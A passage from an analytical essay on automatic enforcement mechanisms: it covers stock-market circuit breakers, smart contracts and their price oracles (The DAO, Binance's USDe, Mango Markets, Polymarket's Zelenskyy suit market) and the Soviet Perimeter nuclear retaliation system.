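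The S&P 500, which sets off the circuit breakers, can also understate a fall early in the day because it uses the previous closing price for any share that has not yet traded. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, examined this effect on 9 March. A fund that tracks the index was already down 7% at about 9:10, before regular trading began. Many shares listed in New York open through a partly manual auction, and only 200 of the 369 in the index had traded by 9:30:03, so the index showed a fall of 5.6%.

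Suppose every share is worth 8% less than the day before, but companies making up 30% of the index by value have not yet traded. The index shows a fall of only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6%. It will not show a 7% fall until companies making up 87.5% of its value have traded. On 9 March the index did not show a 7% fall until 9:34:13, so trading continued for about four minutes after the breaker should have halted it.

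### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker might also bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt. If shares are down 6% and a 7% fall will halt trading, a trader who has to raise cash by the evening has a reason to sell at once, even at a poor price. Others in the same position do too, and their selling pushes the market towards the threshold. This is known as the magnet effect.

The 1997 halts offer some support for the magnet effect. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and by 0.10% a minute between the first halt and the second. There was no clear sign of the effect at the first threshold. The Dow came within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points. Traders had more reason to hurry before the second halt, because it would close the market for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets called the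 speed of the later fall consistent with a magnet effect but not proof of one. The market was already volatile, and the fall slowed just before the Dow reached the second threshold.

In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. On both days, it hit the second threshold within minutes of the market reopening. The regulator suspended the breaker on the night of 7 January, after four trading days.

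Later that year, a committee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market neared a 7% fall, and recommended raising the first American threshold to 10%. But China is not a clean test, because investors had other reasons to sell quickly. The currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Share prices also kept falling that month after the breaker was removed.

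The exchanges' study found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020, and the one member who had also served on the advisory committee changed his or her mind. The study noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the four days with halts it kept falling past 7% but turned before 13%. The low of 12.18% on 16 March is decent evidence against a pull from 13%. The evidence against a pull from 7% is weaker, because a magnet effect would act before the index reached the threshold, and on three of the four days most of the fall had happened before the exchanges opened. Only 18 March had a long approach, of about two hours, and the study's argument does not cover whether selling sped up during it.

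The evidence fits a narrower version of the theory better than either side's general claim. In 1997 and 2016, the rush came when the next halt was less than three percentage points away and would have stopped trading until the following day. In 2020, the next halt was six points away and would have lasted 15 minutes. If this is right, the American threshold most likely to cause a rush is the one at 20%, which has not yet been triggered.

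### Eight emergencies in seven months

The effect of a percentage threshold can also drift if large price swings become more common. South Korea's breaker halts trading for 20 minutes at falls of 8% and 15%, and closes the market at 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). By 29 July 2026, it had halted trading on the country's main share index, the KOSPI, at least eight times that year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). A further halt on 15 October also covered the smaller Kosdaq market (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). By contrast, the S&P 500 fell 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the exchanges' 2021 study.

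On 28 July, the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix fell 9% and 11%, pulling the KOSPI down 8%. Either South Korea had eight market emergencies in seven months, or an 8% fall no longer marks an emergency in a market that depends heavily on a few technology companies. An 8% fall is eight times the normal move for an index that usually moves 1% a day, but less than three times the normal move for one that usually moves 3%. An exchange could tie the threshold to recent price swings, but the threshold would then rise during a crisis, when investors might most want a halt.

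In March 2025, Istanbul's circuit breaker halted trading after police detained the city's mayor. In the United States, the S&P 500 fell about 6% on 4 April, after President Trump announced new tariffs. The fall was too small to trigger a halt but large enough to require the exchanges to review the breaker.

### Trading through the night

*23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that five American exchanges began overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The sessions run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., so investors can now trade for nearly 23 hours a day, five days a week. The market-wide circuit breaker still measures falls in the S&P 500 only during regular hours.

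The new overnight sessions would have shortened some trading halts without any change to the rule's wording. After a 20% fall, exchanges had to halt trading "for the remainder of the trading day", which used to mean until 4 a.m. at the earliest, because no exchange opened before then. With overnight sessions, trading could have resumed at 9 p.m., so a halt that began at 1 p.m. would have lasted 8 hours instead of 15. *SR-PEARL-2026-39* (2026), a filing by the exchange MIAX Pearl, preserves the longer halt by replacing the phrase with an explicit time of 4 a.m. or later on the next trading day, and the other exchanges agreed to do the same. Unlike the rise in the Dow, which nobody planned, the new hours were the exchanges' own plan, so they noticed the problem in time.

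Extending the breaker itself into the night would be harder. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for American securities firms, reports that about 90% of overnight volume is in about 100 securities and that only 174 stocks traded every night over five months. Even if all 174 were in the S&P 500, about two thirds of the companies in the index could be showing old prices. The problem that delayed the halt by four minutes on 9 March 2020 would last all night. Futures on the index trade more actively, and their exchange already limits overnight falls to 7%. But the exchanges argued in their study against using a single traded product as the trigger, because one burst of orders can briefly distort its price.

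For now, each share has its own price limits overnight. For most shares, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) compares the official close with the last sale of ordinary size as of 7:45 p.m., and sets the limits at 20% below the lower price and 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and drops to $90 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. A crash at 2 a.m. could therefore take many shares down by up to a fifth without triggering a market-wide halt until after 9:30 a.m.

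MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) reports a 2025 poll of the exchange's members in which 74% wanted price limits during all open hours. MEMX doubted whether trading halts were also necessary. During the day, trading in a share pauses automatically if its price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. At night, only the limit is automatic. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading to maintain "a fair and orderly market", and the halt then lasts until the session ends. In Kaplow's terms, a standard has replaced a rule, so someone at the exchange must decide whether a halt is warranted. The exchanges intend to propose permanent overnight protections once they have data from the new sessions.

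## Smart contracts and the outside facts they depend on

Smart contracts hold and pay out money on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, describes the aim as merging the making of a contract with its enforcement. Under an ordinary contract, the injured party has to notice the breach, document it, perhaps sue, and then collect, whereas a smart contract moves the money without waiting for these steps.

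A smart contract can read only what is on its ledger, but most contracts concern things outside it. For those, the program needs an oracle, a service that supplies facts about the outside world. Whoever runs the oracle has a large say in what counts as a breach.

### How a program liquidates a loan

Suppose a borrower deposits ten coins worth $2,000 each as collateral and borrows $14,000 from a lending program. The program counts only 80% of the collateral's value, a share known as the liquidation threshold, and divides the result by the debt:

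(10 × 2,000 × 0.8) / 14,000 = 1.14

If this ratio falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take some of the borrower's collateral at a discount, without a warning letter or a hearing.

| Price the oracle reports | Value of the ten coins | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | 1.14 | Nothing happens |
| $1,750 | $17,500 | 1.00 | The loan is at the edge |
| $1,700 | $17,000 | 0.97 | Outsiders may liquidate |
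| $1,400 | $14,000 | 0.80 | The collateral only just covers the debt |

The price in the formula is whatever the oracle reports. If it reports $1,700 while the coin trades at $2,000 everywhere else, the loan is in breach. If the discount is 5% and an outsider repays $7,000 of the loan, the outsider receives coins that the program values at $7,350, which is about 4.3 coins, and sells them elsewhere for about $8,650. The borrower loses the difference of roughly $1,650 because the reported price was wrong.

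Many oracles average the price over time, so that nobody can trigger liquidations with a single trade at an extreme price. But *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) points out that averages may react too slowly in a crash. Suppose the coin drops instantly from $2,000 to $1,300, and the oracle averages over 30 minutes. Ten minutes later, it reports about $1,767. The ratio is still 1.01, so no one can liquidate, although the collateral is now worth $1,000 less than the debt.

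Oracle errors probably cluster during violent price swings, when they do the most harm. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that these swings make manipulation more profitable and congest the network, which delays price updates. Congestion also raises the fees that liquidators pay, so some liquidations become unprofitable just when lenders need them. The argument is theoretical, and measuring the effect would require records of incidents and delays at particular lenders and oracles.

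Even the choice of which price to report favours one side. Stablecoins are designed to stay at one dollar, and a lender can either follow their market price or always value them at a dollar. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) compares what happened under each rule. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell to about 88 cents. The oracle at Aave, a large lending program, reported the drop, and borrowers lost their collateral at the depressed price. In March 2026 another stablecoin, USR, collapsed while the oracles kept reporting a dollar. No one could liquidate anything, and depositors lost $8.55 million.

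The fixed price also gave people a reason to take out new loans. If a coin trades at 50 cents but the program values it at a dollar and lends up to 80% of that value, anyone can buy a million coins for $500,000, borrow $800,000 against them and never repay the loan. The timing in the USR case fits this pattern, because the new loans came after the price had fallen far enough to make the trade profitable.

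A lender that switches from one kind of oracle to the other therefore changes which loans are in breach, even though the 80% in its published terms stays the same. A new bias correction for Soviet nuclear tests produces the same kind of drift.

### A trigger that needs no oracle

Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many smart contracts, has one penalty that doesn't depend on any outside fact. The network relies on validators, who deposit coins as a stake and take turns proposing the next block of transactions. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks for the same turn could help create two versions of the ledger. Anyone who finds both signatures can submit them. The software checks them against the validator's public key, takes part of the stake and expels the validator.

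The two signatures are themselves the offence, so no oracle has to report it. Few of the enforcers described so far have a trigger this close to their rule. But the designers cared about attacks on the ledger, and signing twice is only a proxy for those. An operator who runs a backup machine with the same key can sign twice by accident and lose money just as an attacker would. The method also works only for acts that leave this kind of proof, so it can't verify a price, a delivery or a politician's outfit.

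### The DAO

Even a program that needs no outside facts can do something its users never meant. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from thousands of people who were to vote on how to invest it. On 17 June someone began draining about 3.6 million ether from the fund, then worth more than $50 million.

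The flaw was that when an investor withdrew, the program checked the investor's balance and sent the money before setting the balance to zero. The recipient could itself be a program, written to request another withdrawal as soon as money arrived. Because the balance had not changed yet, the check passed again. An investor with 100 coins who made thirty withdrawals this way would leave with 3,000.

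The code checked whether the recorded balance covered each withdrawal, and every time it did. Investors had understood that they could withdraw only their own share, but the fund's website said that the code prevailed over any description of it. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, called the withdrawals legitimate on that basis, though nobody established who wrote it.

The code also held withdrawn money in a new fund for about four weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave people time to argue. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% favoured taking the money back, though holders of only about a twentieth of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the people running the network treated the withdrawals as theft and adopted new software that moved the coins into a refund contract. This kind of change, called a hard fork, splits off everyone who refuses it. A minority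 refused, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawals still stand as valid transactions.

Developers, miners and exchanges made the decision, though The DAO's terms gave none of them that role. When a bug froze about 514,000 ether in November 2017, the owners of the ether asked for a similar rescue and never got one. Other networks have since used the remedy, and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* mentions a hard fork of Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, to recover $9 million from a hack.

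### 10 October 2025

In October 2025, liquidation programs in crypto markets sold off more in a day than ever before. On the 10th, the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Within 24 hours, exchanges had liquidated over $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Crypto had no market-wide trading halt like the one for American shares.

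Most of these liquidations followed a real fall in prices. The dispute was about collateral on Binance, the largest exchange. Binance is a company, not a smart contract, but its software liquidates accounts by much the same arithmetic. Some customers had pledged USDe, a coin meant to stay at a dollar. That evening USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading close to a dollar elsewhere, and Binance's software valued it using trades on Binance. Under the 80% formula, the ratio for a trader with $100,000 of USDe and a $70,000 debt would have fallen from 1.14 to 0.74.

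The software checked USDe's price on one exchange. Customers thought they had pledged something worth a dollar, as it was almost everywhere else. Binance settled the question itself, without a court or a vote, by paying about $283 million in compensation and changing how it calculated the price. Aave treated USDe as equal in value to another dollar coin, so it did not liquidate its borrowers over the dip. If USDe had really failed, the same rule would have left Aave's depositors with the loss, as it left others with losses on USR.

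The mispriced USDe collateral probably explains why some Binance customers lost their positions, but not why the market fell. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the episode a "collateral-depeg cascade", which suggests that the collateral drove the crash, but the timing makes this doubtful. Binance said that the market hit bottom at about 21:20 GMT and that USDe fell far from its peg only after 21:36. Binance had an interest in saying so, but data from a rival exchange, Hyperliquid, fit its account. Forced closures there were most intense between 21:16 and 21:21, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Outsiders can't check the collateral's role in detail, because Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations.

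The closures on Hyperliquid also hit traders who had breached nothing. The exchange deals in perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on a price in which the losers' money pays the winners. When losers run out of collateral faster than the exchange can sell their positions, it also closes some of the winners' positions, which is known as auto-deleveraging. It closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day. A trader who had correctly bet on a fall, and whose account met every requirement, could have the position closed while the price was still falling.

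### Mango Markets

In the Mango Markets case, the oracle reported a real trading price, but one man had driven that price up. Mango was a trading and lending program with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to build a huge position in MNGO perpetual futures and bought the token on the exchanges that Mango's oracle tracked. A position on 100 million tokens gains $50 million if the price rises by 50 cents. Eisenberg used gains like this as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' deposits, which he withdrew before the price collapsed.

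The code tested whether the collateral, at the oracle's price, covered the loan. Eisenberg called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy". Prosecutors called it fraud and market manipulation, arguing that he had faked the value of the collateral and never meant to repay. Mango's token holders first voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest. The vote did not bind prosecutors, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

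In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian undid all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, a ruling that did not decide any question about smart contracts. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires deception, because he found none. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. He wrote that the button could just as well have said "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform measured its value automatically.

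The ruling was narrower than a win for the view that whatever the code permits is allowed, which is how DL News' *‘Code is law’ just won in court in victory for DeFi* took it. As WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains, the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Mango's own workings were irrelevant to that question.

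Prosecutors appealed and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that borrowing means intending to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum "Health Ratio" until they had repaid. Eisenberg could answer that the guide explains when the program will liquidate a loan and is not a promise by the borrower. The prosecutors' comparison with ordinary finance is harder to answer, because banks also approve loans by computer, and inflating the numbers their software uses is still considered dishonest. Prosecutors add that people controlled Mango's code and could pause it, as they did once the money was gone. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

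Another judge has reached a similar result. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million in 12 seconds from the owners of trading bots on Ethereum. The bots ran "sandwich attacks", in which a program spots someone's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price and sells straight afterwards. The brothers used a software flaw to turn this tactic against the bots. Their first trial ended in 2025 with a hung jury, and one of their lawyers then cited Eisenberg's acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She found that they had told no lies in carrying out the plan, so the fraud charges failed. Ifeng's *MIT brothers acquitted of taking $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds* (2026) reports that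 she expressly left open whether their conduct was ethical or broke some law that prosecutors had not charged.

Both acquittals depend on the definition of wire fraud. A legislature could forbid draining a lending program by manipulating its oracle, and the argument that nobody lied would then be no defence.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events through smart contracts, often has to base payouts on news reports, which are harder to interpret than prices. In 2025 it offered a bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to the rules quoted in *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, an anonymous brief for the losing side, the answer would be "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in one between 22 May and 30 June, with "a consensus of credible reporting"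 as the source.

On 24 June, Zelensky wore a jacket and trousers to a NATO event. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says they seemed to be made of the same fabric but cut less traditionally than a classic suit. According to Bankless, dozens of news outlets, including the BBC and The New York Times, called the outfit a suit.

The code that pays out the bets checks only which answer has come from UMA, an oracle that works by voting. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody objects within a short period, in which case holders of the UMA token vote, with more tokens giving more votes. Here the first proposed answer was "Yes", and challengers disputed it.

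The voters rejected "Yes" three times, by majorities of 92.7%, 93.8% and 93.3%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. In the first two votes they found that he had not yet worn a suit, and in the third that he had not worn one at all. The market closed at "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

Majorities that large may not reflect what voters believed, because UMA takes a little of the stake of anyone who votes with the minority. A voter therefore does best by predicting how others will vote. Once most people expect "No", voting "No" is the safe choice even for someone who thought the president was wearing a suit.

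The other objection is financial. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that all UMA tokens combined were worth only $95 million, and that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote. Acting together, they would need only about another 20% for a majority, and they were free to bet on the result. Comparing the $95 million with the $242 million in trading volume exaggerates the temptation, because volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands. There is also no proof that the ten colluded.

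On the wording, the "Yes" bettors had the better case. The rule named press reports as its source, and much of the press had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. The "No" side had a precedent, because an identical market in May had ended in "No" after he wore a similar outfit. The anonymous brief calls the rule "a binary logic tree" that left nothing to interpret, but it also concedes that the rule never defined a suit by tailoring or tie, which is where people disagreed. H. L. A. Hart described the same problem with a rule banning vehicles from a park, which leaves unclear whether roller skates count. Putting the payout in code moved the doubtful case from a judge to token holders, who did not have to give reasons as a judge would.

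### Is code law?

The phrase "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to warn that software constrains people much as laws do. In crypto it has come to mean that people are entitled to do anything the code allows.

There is a serious case for enforcing smart contracts exactly as written. Anyone can read the terms in advance, and no official can bend them afterwards for a friend. Courts are slow and costly, and Levy, a critic of smart contracts, accepts that rich and experienced litigants tend to win there. A self-executing agreement might spare poorer people that contest. Exceptions also go to those with influence, and the owners of the ether frozen in 2017 did not get one. If traders know that a large enough loss will be reversed, they have less reason to check the code before trusting it with their money.

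The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can provide for every contingency, so much depends on who has the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. A smart contract can also be incomplete, even though its program produces some result for every input, because the parties may not have agreed to that result. The DAO's code determined what would happen when someone made repeated withdrawals, but almost none of its investors had considered that outcome, let alone accepted it.

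Levy also argues that people often leave contracts incomplete on purpose. Some include terms they know a court would not enforce, such as a penalty for infidelity in a marriage contract, to tell each other what they expect. Some keep terms vague so that a long relationship can adapt. The law professor Stewart Macaulay found in a 1963 study that businessmen planned a surprising amount of their dealings only loosely. People also often choose not to use a right they could enforce. A landlord can let a good tenant pay a week late and give nothing up, whereas a smart lock would have locked the tenant out.

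Levy's argument is strong for landlords, suppliers and spouses, who have to keep dealing with the other party. It is weaker for a borrower who pledges coins to a pool of anonymous lenders, because they have no relationship to protect and instant liquidation is part of why strangers will lend at all. Grossman and Hart's point still applies, because somebody chose the oracle and somebody will decide what happens when it fails. In the four disputes, that power belonged to the people running Ethereum, to Binance, to American courts and to UMA's voters. Few of the people who lost money had thought of any of them as parties to the contract.

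### The European rule on stopping smart contracts

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, vendors must build in a way to terminate or interrupt the contract safely, control who has access, keep the code and transaction records, and make sure the program matches the agreement behind it. The article does not cover ordinary crypto loans or prediction markets, so it would not have applied to any of the four disputes.

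The duty to build in a stop may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that would delete the requirements in Article 36. In a policy paper, the German business school Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion and calls the article impracticable. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) took up the smart contract provisions in June. In July the governments were still negotiating their own compromise text, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The duty remains law until the Parliament and the governments agree on a final text and it takes effect.

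## Perimeter and other plans for automatic nuclear retaliation

Russia probably still operates Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering a nuclear counterattack even if an enemy has killed the country's leaders. The people running Ethereum could return stolen coins, and Binance could pay compensation for a bad price, but nobody can reverse a nuclear launch. Perimeter's designers therefore had to decide in advance which signs would prove an attack and whether a person would make the final decision. Accounts still conflict on whether a person would.

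### Killing the leaders first

Nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that an attack will bring retaliation. Soviet missile crews needed an order from the country's leaders to launch. An attack that destroyed Moscow and its communication lines, which strategists call a decapitating strike, might therefore have left thousands of working warheads that nobody could fire.

In the early 1980s, Soviet officials feared a surprise American nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes how the Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for preparations for one. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that his office treated those years as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. He thought the Pershing II missiles that the United States was deploying in Europe could have only one target, the leadership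 in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His recollections appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon contractor's collection of interviews.

A government with this fear can prepare to launch within minutes of a warning, before the enemy's missiles land. It can also make sure that a launch order will get through after they land, which was Perimeter's purpose.

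### From the preliminary command to the launch

The arms control researcher Podvig (2025) gives the fullest description of the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, the Soviet command network physically could not carry out a launch order. If the General Staff, the military's central command, received a credible warning of attack, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably included the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals known as nuclear suitcases. This command opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

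The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order the launch itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Former officials give slightly different lists of the sensors, which together cover light, radioactivity, air pressure and ground shaking. Drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's history of the system, Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three duty officers in a deep bunker would make the final choice.

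If the order went out, command rockets would take off from hardened silos or mobile launchers and fly over the country's missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch codes. The surviving missiles would receive the codes directly and fire without any action by their crews.

A broken link to Moscow had no effect in peacetime, but it counted towards a launch once the leaders had sent the preliminary command. The command therefore changed the system from fail-safe to fail-deadly. Blair (1993) calls the General Staff's activating signal a "fail deadly" message in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the article that made Perimeter widely known in the West. According to Blair, the signal contained part of the codes that otherwise kept lower ranks from launching.

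### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the General Staff tested the chain. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The two launches were 40 minutes apart. Western satellites observed the test, but Smith (2009) writes in *The Dead Hand* that it seemed unexceptional and was soon forgotten.

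Nobody disputes that the test showed a rocket could launch a distant missile without any action by the missile's crew. But the two flights look the same from space whether a person or a circuit gave the order, so the test doesn't show which one made the final decision.

### Who made the last decision

In December 1992 Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet rocket forces, told the American interviewer John Hines about a system called Dead Hand. It would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the command centres and leaders were gone, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off. Korobushin answered that the system was switched off and was only for use in a crisis.

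Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, so it "was never realized". According to the record that Hines and colleagues made of this conversation, Akhromeev acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin.

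Korobushin and Surikov cannot both be right. Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate, because he was explaining to an American why targeting Soviet leaders would have been futile. Surikov had less to gain from reporting that the army had rejected his own design. But the interviewers wrote up both conversations from notes instead of recordings, and a phrase like "would launch" can easily mean either a plan or a working machine.

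A 1985 memo supports Surikov. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the memo, in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's department for military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate in a crisis. Perimeter had passed its major test the year before. Belyakov was one of the officials best placed to know how it worked, so his complaint suggests that it still required a human decision.

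Blair based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, saw the crew as a safeguard. According to Beudot, Yarynich thought the officers might refuse to launch because there would be little point once half the globe had been destroyed. Blair and Yarynich may well have been describing the same bunker, since a person who has to turn a key can refuse, even if the manual lists the step as mechanical.

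Podvig concludes that the automatic mode never had enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in that mode, so a person would still have had to assess the situation. He says it is unknown how much freedom the crew had. His description of the reserve post draws on a book by Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

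The evidence therefore suggests that a person had to decide whether to launch, at least in the version that entered service in 1985. But it consists only of one memo, a few interviews given years later and a book by a participant, and there is little evidence of what Russia has changed since.

It's also unclear how much of a safeguard a human decision would have been. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button once the checklist was complete, but an incident from the mid-1970s suggests otherwise. A malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces, and only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. Officers in exercises also tended to call headquarters to confirm a launch order. A Perimeter crew could not have done this, since headquarters' silence was one of the conditions for launching.

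The United States dealt with the threat of decapitation by giving more people the authority to launch. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's.

### Restraint without deterrence

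Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made war by mistake less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack has to decide quickly whether to retaliate, based on a radar warning that may be false. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

Suppose the leaders think there is a 10% chance that an alarm is real. If it is real and they wait, they expect only a 30% chance of still getting a launch order through. Waiting then carries a 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% risk of being destroyed without retaliating, while launching at once carries a 90% risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Frightened leaders might still choose to launch. If Perimeter raises the chance of a later launch from 30% to 90%, the risk of waiting falls to 1%, and the case for launching early becomes much weaker.

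The size of this benefit depends on what the Soviet leaders would have done without Perimeter. Beudot says their policy had been to launch on warning. Korobushin said his forces built their controls to launch as soon as they detected an attack, and Surikov said the real plan was to strike first. Podvig, who has studied the procedures most closely, says Soviet planners rejected launch on warning in the late 1960s and chose to absorb an attack before answering it. If he is right, Perimeter made the existing policy more believable to the leaders who would have to follow it, but didn't end a policy of launch on warning.

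The standard objection, made in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), is that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. By Schelling's reasoning about threats, a commitment works only if the opponent can see it. Belyakov understood this, and his memo proposed to activate the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviet government never gave this notice, and Podvig writes that it didn't try to explain even the basic principles of its command procedures to Washington. Perimeter was therefore close to useless as a deterrent until the 1990s. The objection does not apply to the argument about restraint, however, since only the Soviet leaders had to know about Perimeter for that purpose.

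Restraint also has a drawback, because leaders who want to benefit from waiting must first send the preliminary command, which puts the system in its fail-deadly state during a crisis. Podvig says they might do so fairly readily, since the command isn't a launch order.

### Three sensors with one cause

A launch that requires several signals at once seems very safe. Suppose that each of three sensors gives a false signal in one of every 1,000 periods of crisis. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together with probability

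1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

Now suppose that a single event, such as a software fault in the computer that collects the readings, produces all three false signals at once in one of every 100,000 crises. This shared cause is 10,000 times as likely as three separate false signals occurring together by coincidence, so it accounts for practically all the risk.

| Sensors that must agree | Chance that independent errors coincide | Total chance, including the shared cause |
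|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

The second sensor improves safety about ninetyfold, the third by about a tenth, and the fourth hardly at all. After that, engineers would do more good by spending money on looking for shared causes than on another sensor.

A shared cause need not involve a malfunction. If a nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow by accident after the leaders had sent the preliminary command, the sensors would correctly register light, radiation, pressure and shaking. If the line to the General Staff also went dead, all the conditions might be met although nobody had attacked. A living leader could allow for an accident, and Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated even a single detonation as one and not retaliated. The bunker crew would have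 to guess whether there had been an attack. The sensors also cannot identify an attacker, so a Chinese bomb and an American one would produce much the same readings.

Soviet designers wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be about as small as that of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They could calculate such a figure but never confirm it from experience. If a device runs for *n* days without failing, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of failure is below roughly 3/*n* a day. Forty trouble-free years, or 14,600 days, would show only that the daily chance is below about 1 in 4,900. Trouble-free years are even weaker evidence for a system that is normally switched off.

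Models of accidental war often use fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The American research institute RAND used them to study three routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, one of which begins with a false indication of attack in Dead Hand. A fault tree multiplies probabilities wherever several things must go wrong together, so it underestimates the risk if it leaves out a cause they share.

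### False alarms in Soviet early warning

Podvig's history of Soviet false alarms describes a case in which warnings at several command centres had a single cause. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East. As a demonstration, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, a computer processed the path of an American missile, meant for calibration, as a real attack.

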